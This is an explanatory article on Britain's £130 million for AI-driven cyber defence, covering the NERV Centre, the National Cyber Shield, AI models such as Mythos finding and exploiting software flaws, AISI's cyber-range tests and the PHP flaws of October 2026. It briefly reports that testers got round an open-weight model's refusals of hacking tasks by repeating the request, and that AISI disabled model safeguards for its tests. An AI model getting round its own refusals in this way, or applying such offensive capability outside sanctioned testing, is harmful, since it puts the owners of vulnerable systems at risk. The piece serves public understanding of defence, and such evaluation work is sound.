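# Britain's £130 million for AI cyber defence: the NERV Centre, the National Cyber Shield and the Manchester centre

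## What was announced in October 2026 and how the £130 million is made up

On 24 October 2026 the UK Treasury announced £130 million for two programmes that will use AI to defend British computer systems. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, or NERV Centre, gets £70 million to search for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure (the systems behind essential services such as energy, water, health, transport and finance) and in the wider economy. The National Cyber Shield gets £60 million to build defences out of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The Treasury also named an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester, which will train government specialists.

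HM Treasury announced the sums in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a news release published on a Saturday, four days before the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, delivered his first Budget. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported the announcement alongside the previous week's disruption, when flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, forced government sites across Europe offline. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) described a longer build-up of pressure on governments after security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The PHP flaws probably drew attention to the funding more than they prompted it, since ministers were already discussing a national cyber shield in April.

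### The basic terms

Suppose a company has sold the same front-door lock to a hundred thousand households, and a sharp knock in the right spot opens it. This fault is a vulnerability, which in computing means a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day as long as the company doesn't know about it and so has no repair to offer. A burglar who has worked out where and how hard to knock has an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability to get in.

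Security specialists use the term "exposure" when a system has a vulnerability that an attacker can reach, whether or not anyone has tried it yet. In the same way, a faulty lock is much more dangerous on a door that opens onto the street than on one inside a gated courtyard. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability, like a replacement part that the lock company eventually posts to its customers.

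A patch does nothing until someone installs it. A year after its release, some owners will still not have installed it, and others will never have known which software they were running. Some legacy systems, which are old and hard or impossible to update but still in use, won't be able to take the patch at all. Specialists use the term remediation for removing or containing a vulnerability on a particular system, by a patch or by other means.

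The lock comparison also helps explain the NERV Centre's awkward name, which refers to both vulnerabilities and exposures. A faulty lock is a vulnerability, and a house where that lock faces the street is an exposure. Somebody who wants to prevent burglaries needs a list of both. The Treasury's one-sentence description of the centre mentions only vulnerabilities.

### The arithmetic

NERV and the Cyber Shield account for the full £130 million, with one receiving £70 million and the other £60 million. No funding figure for the Manchester centre has been published. EconoTimes, in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), added up the priced items in the Treasury's announcement and listed the Manchester centre without a figure. Stan describes the centre as part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), so its money may come from the NCSC's own budget or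 from one of the two big programmes, but this is guesswork. A month after the announcement, Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, still attributed the £130 million (about $170 million) to NERV and the Cyber Shield alone.

Of the Cyber Shield's £60 million, £25 million is a challenge fund for which British AI and cyber security firms can put forward ideas. Part of the remaining £35 million may go on what the Treasury calls "scoping" for a regulatory sandbox, which would let firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. For now, the government is paying to work out what a sandbox would look like. The Treasury gave no further breakdown of the £35 million and none of NERV's £70 million. As Stan pointed out, it also did not say when the tools will go into use or how far they will act without human oversight.

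NERV and the Cyber Shield are two of four security programmes worth £415 million in total. Defence against biological threats gets £165 million, more than the two cyber programmes together. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gets £120 million. The Treasury also costed another £206 million of measures outside security, mostly to support British AI companies and chip design.

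| Item | Sum | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| NERV Centre | £70m | 24 October |
| National Cyber Shield (including the £25m challenge fund) | £60m | 24 October |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | 24 October |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | 24 October |
| **Four security programmes** | **£415m** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in UK AI companies | £60m | 24 October |
| Research and development procurement | £60m | 24 October |
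| Local AI partnerships | £30m | 24 October |
| AI Economics Institute (over three years) | £23m | 24 October |
| Chip design academy | £18m | 24 October |
| AI challenge prize | £15m | 24 October |
| **All priced items of 24 October** | **£621m** | |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 28 October |
| Cyber security in public services | £24m | 28 October |
| Manchester centre | none published | 24 October |

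EconoTimes calculated the £621 million total itself. The government never presented that total, and most news outlets rounded it to £600 million or "more than £600 million". Some also misreported what the money was for. The headline of Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m* (2026) describes the whole amount as spending on defence against AI threats to health and security, when about a third of it goes to industry, research and skills. The table leaves out up to £200 million in support that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to the new biosecurity laboratory, because it consists of computing resources, model access and technical help, and British taxpayers are not paying for it.

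### What the Budget changed

Healey delivered the Budget on 28 October and left the £70 million and the £60 million unchanged. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, a report for the business newspaper City AM, lists both amounts along with two new items. The first is £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents as defenders.

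The Budget's other new item is £24 million for cyber security in public services, including hospitals, schools and local authorities. That brings the Budget's total for cyber defence to £154 million, of which £130 million is for the two named AI programmes. Ministers will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. This could matter more than either sum because it concerns the companies that make the technology, but so far ministers have promised only to consult.

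After the Budget, the headline total rose to more than £700 million. The published items of £621 million, £40 million and £24 million add up to £685 million. The difference may plausibly be the £10 million a year that the Treasury had also promised for research into how AI will change jobs. EconoTimes left this money out of its total, and two or more years of it would close the gap. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) gives the same £700 million, alongside a plan to offer important data centres priority connections to the electricity grid in return for commitments on jobs, water supplies and local communities. The grid plan is not part of the £130 million.

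### How many years, and is the money new?

The annual value of the £130 million cannot yet be worked out from public information, because the Treasury gave no dates for either cyber programme. It did for other items in the same announcement, such as £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for the jobs research. If spent over two years, £70 million would pay for a substantial operation at £35 million a year, but over five years it would come to £14 million a year.

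HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that all its policies are "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031-32. This means that the government has included the cost in its plans for tax and borrowing. That assurance does not show how the Treasury will spread the cyber money across those years, or whether a department had to give up something else to get it. Later running costs will presumably depend on the next spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

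The Treasury's wording gives some hints about whether the money is new. It described both the AISI money and the £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund as "additional", which plainly means a top-up. Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that the government had launched the fund in April with £500 million. The Treasury called the NERV Centre "new", and there is no sign of an earlier body by that name, so the £70 million may well be new too. For the Cyber Shield, the Treasury wrote only that it was "investing" £60 million. Work on the Shield was already under way, since NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) is a page in an annual review covering the twelve months to the end of August. That work must have had funding before October, and it is unclear whether the £60 million adds to that funding or replaces it.

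### Who does what

The Treasury's entries for NERV and the Cyber Shield do not name the department that will hold the money. The Treasury decides how much departments may spend but does not run cyber defences itself.

On 12 October, twelve days before the funding announcement, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across departments, published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with three other bodies. In it, the government promised to extend two pilots that had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its own systems, and to prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents. The Budget's funding for an agentic security unit appears to be for the second promise.

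It is harder to tell which department is responsible for technology, because the government has rearranged its departments. At the start of 2026 it was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport co-published the announcement on AI defences, while the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the AI minister's speech from the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Either the digital or the business department could therefore be the one responsible.

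GCHQ is the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. Most of its work is secret, and the NCSC is its public-facing part. The NCSC is the country's technical authority on cyber security. It publishes guidance, warns organisations about threats and helps to manage serious incidents. The NCSC describes the Cyber Shield as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response".

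AISI studies AI models. It tests the most powerful ones before release, and in the spring it measured how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack computer systems. Roughly, AISI finds out what an attacker could do with a given model, and the NCSC helps people withstand such attacks. Both work on AI agents, and the Cabinet Office has them working together on how to respond to incidents that involve one.

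### Earlier money, and a change of government

The £130 million announced in October was the third sizeable sum for cyber security in ten months. In January, DSIT published its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) for securing public services. The plan is usually said to cost £210 million, though that figure does not appear in the department's own summary. The summary is more about management than technology. In it, DSIT promises clear expectations for how public bodies handle cyber security, with measurable objectives.

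In April the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, announced £90 million at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, in Glasgow. The Record, in *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), described this as a package for the country's digital defences in general, but Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the money was to help small and medium-sized businesses, partly by getting them to adopt Cyber Essentials, a government standard for basic protections. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) Jarvis also asked large organisations to sign a pledge to treat cyber security as a matter for their boards, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer. This plan is separate from January's similarly named plan for government.

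The Cyber Shield first became public at the same conference. Computer Weekly reported in *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* that Jarvis was "laying the groundwork" for a national capability and asking AI companies to help build it.

The government changed between that speech and the Budget. GOV.UK now labels January's plan as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Rachel Reeves was Chancellor and Liz Kendall was Technology Secretary in that government, according to the government release *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. Healey's Budget came from the next government. Jarvis was Security Minister before and after the change, which may help explain why the Shield survived it.

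The three sums do not share a common period and fund different things, so it would be a mistake to add them together as £430 million for cyber security in 2026. January's plan was for public bodies, and April's money was for smaller firms. October's £130 million is for AI tools meant to work across infrastructure and the whole economy. The Budget item closest to a continuation of January's plan is the much smaller £24 million for hospitals, schools and councils.

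### The incidents behind the spending

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told the Glasgow conference that his teams were handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The rate had hardly changed since the previous October, but most of the incidents now came directly or indirectly from foreign states. He gave a second figure in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and that it believes states were involved in about 75% of them. One news report gives a shorter period for the 200, but this report follows RUSI because it hosted the lecture. The two figures are separate counts, although four a week also comes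 to about 208 a year. The first counts incidents by how serious they were, and the second by what they affected. The 75% covers only incidents that the NCSC managed and not, as RUSI's headline suggests, all attacks on British infrastructure.

Horne also said in his lecture that the NCSC expects attackers will probably be using AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. Somebody has already found these flaws, while the stated job of the £70 million centre is to identify vulnerabilities.

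## How good AI models have become at finding software flaws

Until recently, finding new flaws in well-tested software was slow work for a small number of specialists. Spending £70 million on a centre to look for them makes more sense if AI models can now do much of that work, and most of the evidence that they can dates from 2026. On 7 April that year, the American company Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. The same month, in Glasgow, Jarvis called for a national cyber shield.

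Anthropic reported that its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days in only a few weeks, many of them critical, with some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, according to the company's technical write-up, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines over a network. Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). An Anthropic manager told Axios that Mythos could find "tens of thousands" of flaws, but this was a claim about its ability, not a count of flaws found.

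Mythos had improved even more at turning flaws into exploits. In March, Anthropic's researchers described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. They gave it a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attributed the improvement to general progress in coding and reasoning, which implies that any company that builds a better general model may also make it better at hacking.

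### How a model looks for a flaw

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code into a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. They gave the model a short prompt, essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code until it found a possible flaw, such as one part of the program relying on a limit that another part never enforced. It then ran the program to check, and if the result was unclear, it added some logging and tried again. Finally, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with the steps to reproduce it.

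A large program has thousands of files, so the researchers first have the model rate each one from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists fixed values gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy takes a different file so that they don't all report the same flaw. Another copy reads each report and throws out flaws that are real but trivial.

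The older automated method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing works well and costs little to run, but it doesn't take into account what the program is for. Random inputs may never trigger a fault that appears only under very unusual conditions. Human reviewers can identify such conditions by reasoning, as the model does, but they are slow and there are few of them.

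Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg, a free software library that nearly every major video service relies on, so heavily that they have written papers on how to do it. Mythos nevertheless found a 16-year-old flaw there that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The flaw appears only when a video frame is divided into vastly more pieces than any real video uses. It was not especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from it. The discovery is therefore better evidence that Mythos notices flaws other methods miss than that those flaws are always serious.

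The searches were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is the fair measure of the cost. NERV's £70 million would pay for more than 4,500 such searches, so computing costs are unlikely to limit the centre.

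Most of the published examples are errors in how a program handles memory, partly because these are easy to confirm. A standard checking tool raises an alarm when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, which shows that the model hasn't imagined the flaw. Logic errors, such as a website showing one patient another patient's records, have no equally simple check, and the evidence that AI can find them is weaker.

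### How many of the findings hold up

Anthropic hired outside security specialists to check the model's reports before passing them on. By April they had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this that they had more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

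That extrapolation is uncertain because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, which differs slightly from how often the model reports flaws that don't exist. Still, the reviewers would hardly have agreed with the model so often if a large share of its reports had been false.

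When Anthropic published these figures, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, or roughly a few dozen out of thousands. It would be unfair to blame the makers, because many probably hadn't yet heard about the flaws. Anthropic practises coordinated disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that a patch is ready when the flaw becomes public. People reviewed the flaws before that step, to avoid overwhelming volunteer programmers with reports, and the project was only weeks old.

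The secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking most of the claims in April. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of documents describing some of the flaws. Once it releases the documents, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that it already had them in April.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave industry partners and open-source developers early access to the model so they could search their own systems for flaws. Stanley's *The Zero-Day Machine* lists eleven partners. Four are big technology companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business), two make chips (Broadcom and Nvidia) and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. None of them is British. British organisations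 would still benefit from patches to the Apple or Microsoft products they use, but they would not get patches for software that only they run. The British government was able to test the model, though, through AISI.

### AISI's tests

AISI has measured the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, at first by questioning chatbots and later by setting practical tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of practical task. The first is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a purpose-built target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos succeeded on them 73% of the time.

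Each of those puzzles tests one skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practice attacks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

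Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology (the computers that control physical machinery). It got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the machinery, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would perform against a real power station.

AISI's ranges had no active defenders and lacked many of the security tools that real companies use, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The ranges' designers had also planted the weaknesses for an attacker to find, so in April the evidence about unknown flaws in real software came from the company that had built the model, not from independent tests.

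Progress since then has been quick. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones three times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* highlighted AISI's comment that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, as one would expect if hacking skill comes from general ability.

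In the same post, AISI estimated how quickly models were improving. It estimates how long each of its narrower tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

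The 4.7-month figure is rough. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. Mythos completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the model's limit.

By December AISI had a harder range, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped to review the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

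| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | Cooling Tower | none |
| Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (later version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
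| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the five hours in Constantin's headline can't be typical. Even the slower model cost far less than two days of a skilled human attacker's time would.

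Zero Energy partly addresses the objection to the earlier tests, because the models had to find routes that nobody had prepared for them. Its machines also ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which would normally make them refuse this sort of work. The network was small, with no cloud services and none of the old clutter that real organisations build up, though that clutter would probably have made the attack easier.

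A bank with a good security team watching its network round the clock might well have caught these attacks. Many smaller organisations have no such team, so the missing defenders are not much of a caveat for them. The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describing the progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

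### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic and OpenAI can decide who uses their strongest models and can watch for misuse. They have no such control if somebody else publishes an equally good model with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users can strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got round this by asking again a few times.

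The gap between the best closed and open models is therefore roughly the time that defenders have to prepare. On 16 October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the gap at six to seven months for cyber security, based on the scores of the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, using different tests and the earlier GLM-5.2. AISI's comparable figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's estimate, because models currently improve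 a lot in a few months.

The Treasury announced its £130 million at about the time when the head start from Mythos was due to end. Mythos was announced on 7 April, so a lead of six to seven months would end between early October and early November. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat so large a jump, so an open model may not have matched Mythos by then.

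This head start is also short compared with the time it takes to fix flaws. Anthropic allows up to 135 days (about four and a half months) between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing the details. If a patch took that long, Epoch's figure of six or seven months would leave users about two months to install it. On AISI's lowest estimate of four months, the head start would end before the 135 days did. This calculation is rough because makers often patch before the deadline, but the 135 days also don't start until somebody has found and checked the flaw.

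### Does finding flaws help attackers or defenders?

AI models could leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit, because software makers can use them to search their own code before release and remove what they find. Carlini and colleagues expected this to happen in the long run, and compared it with the history of fuzzing. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers. They did, but today they are essential to the security of open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues were less confident about the short run, and wrote that attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release their models carelessly.

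In August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that AI was already helping defenders to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and called this period "the defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the signatories have a commercial interest because they sell the AI models they recommend for this work, though that doesn't make them wrong.

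Most defenders don't see the code before attackers do. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and PHP are open-source, so attackers have been able to read their code for as long as anyone else. Flaws in PHP took government websites offline in October. A company that keeps its code secret does see it first, but Mythos could also find ways to attack closed software. Hospitals and water companies usually buy their software from someone else, so they have to wait for the supplier to find and fix the flaws.

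Attackers often need more than one flaw, though there is some truth in the pessimists' argument that they need only one while defenders must fix them all. In one case Mythos had to combine four separate flaws to build a browser exploit. It also found a flaw in the software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. An attack on a whole network takes many more steps, and an alert defender may notice any of them. Defenders also have an advantage, because one patch closes a flaw to all attackers on every machine where it is installed.

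The weak point is the delay between fixing a flaw and installing the update. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers work in public, so attackers can see a fix in the code before it reaches users and use it to locate the flaw. Finding and fixing more flaws will give attackers more of these clues. An organisation that installs updates once a quarter is exposed for months, compared with a short time for people whose browsers update automatically.

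Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks that AI favours attackers for a different reason. He argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a stranger's server by mistake, the attacker loses very little, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own systems takes a much bigger risk. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared, which supported the optimists' view.

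In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to easily obtained hacking tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers it saw used no new flaws, but AI helped them exploit old ones faster and in more places. Earlier that month, the NCSC had blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

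On balance, using AI to find software flaws seems to favour defenders who can act quickly on what it finds, but it favours attackers when defenders can't. Google and Apple can search their own code and send a patch to millions of phones within days. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner gains much less, and may be worse off if a flaw in the scanner becomes public and can't be patched.

### A flaw that no patch can remove

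An even harder case came to light on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public.

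The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics itself, so they affect every product that relies on it, and patching individual products won't fix them. Users need to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards that rely on different mathematics. The US standards body NIST chose these standards to withstand future quantum computers, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them.

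An earlier sign that AI could do this kind of work came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also found a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern algorithms that are in use, as the NCSC confirmed two days before the companies' statement.

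Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He also said it was unrelated to a paper Anthropic had published three days earlier about a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards. Because the details are secret, his confirmation is about the best evidence outsiders have, although he didn't say how the NCSC had verified the discovery.

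Secrecy may not last long, because if two companies can separately find such weaknesses within months, a third may too, and its models may be open. Cryptographers had at least already begun to replace the older methods. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that AI could hardly have become good at code-breaking at a better time, because the world was choosing new standards and could test them properly.

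About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and people with reputable, automatically updated devices will get it without doing anything. Other systems are harder to change, and some have the old algorithms built in so deeply that they would have to be rebuilt. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urges organisations to be ready to change their cryptography as the science advances, so that they don't get stuck like this again. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that this was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to have moved their own systems by the middle of 2027.

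## The PHP flaws that took government websites offline

On 21 October 2026, three days before the Treasury's announcement, public bodies in several countries took their own websites down because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. When someone opens a page on a council's website, PHP code typically fetches the data, assembles the page and sends it to their browser. Visitors never see this happen, and the people in charge of the site may not think much about PHP either, because it usually sits underneath other software, such as the publishing system WordPress.

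Nearly 70% of websites needed the update, Krebs reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). That figure is an estimate of how many sites use PHP, and attackers could not necessarily have broken into all of them that day. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, a site could be vulnerable even if its owners had made no mistakes in their own code.

### The two flaws

Both flaws involve how PHP handles errors. PHP gives each request for a page a limited amount of memory and stops the request if it needs more. With the first flaw, if a request hit that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). This corrupted the server's memory, which an outsider could exploit to run their own code on the server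 without logging in. With the second flaw, after a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

An attacker who can run code on a server can steal its data, change its pages or install a hidden way back in. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the account by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that attackers could also read pieces of the server's memory, which may contain other people's passwords.

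The memory-limit flaw is CVE-2026-109618, and the other is CVE-2026-109619. Both have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Every PHP version of the last decade, going back to version 5.4, has at least one of them. PHP's developers fixed them in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. They no longer update version 8.1 or anything older, so anyone running those versions had to upgrade or get fixes elsewhere.

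### Early warnings

People had come close to finding the memory-limit flaw several times. *php2shell* (2026), a history of the flaws by the security firm Calif that is partly a comic strip, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a way to attack PHP through its memory limit. He considered it so serious that he kept his exploit private. In 2020 somebody told the PHP project that certain long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. The problem looked harmless, and little came of the report.

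The next warning came out of a 2024 security audit funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. While fixing a problem the auditors had reported, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of this flaw. The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it but couldn't work out how, and had more obviously dangerous flaws to deal with.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, is therefore right that the maintainers knew about the bug, though they didn't know it would let anyone break in. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's development, says they developed several competing fixes but couldn't agree on one. Each fix risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many PHP extension developers. The team made decisions by consensus, few developers understood that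 part of the code, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure". Its account contradicts Greig (2026), who wrote in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the maintainers took no action.

### What the AI contributed

Calif began a new audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Calif says it found a first version of the flaw on 1 August, and it reported a working attack to PHP on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. On 24 August, Wiz reported further ways to exploit it.

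According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently discovered both flaws. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol only with Calif's find, not with Wiz's work on the second flaw. Tzadik and colleagues credit "frontier models" in general. Calif's history lists Calif, OpenAI and Wiz as joint discoverers of both flaws.

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network, so a model can help find a flaw in software that most of the web relies on without being able to take over a well-defended company. Calif hadn't expected to find anything critical, because it believed every AI lab had already searched PHP thoroughly. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year. The model had help from Calif, which attributes its success to "asking the right questions" about Esser's findings from 2004.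 A researcher at Calif had followed those findings when he was young.

The AI seems to have made the bigger difference in turning the flaw into an exploit. An attacker had to combine several errors and adapt the attack to each target's memory layout, which took a lot of testing and debugging. Tzadik and colleagues said this was close to the limit of what human researchers could do, and that frontier models let them build exploits for several applications within hours. Wiz sells security products and OpenAI sells the models, so both have reasons to emphasise the AI's role. But the PHP Foundation's account supports the main point, because its team had known about the memory problem for two years and understood its full impact only after the reports in August.

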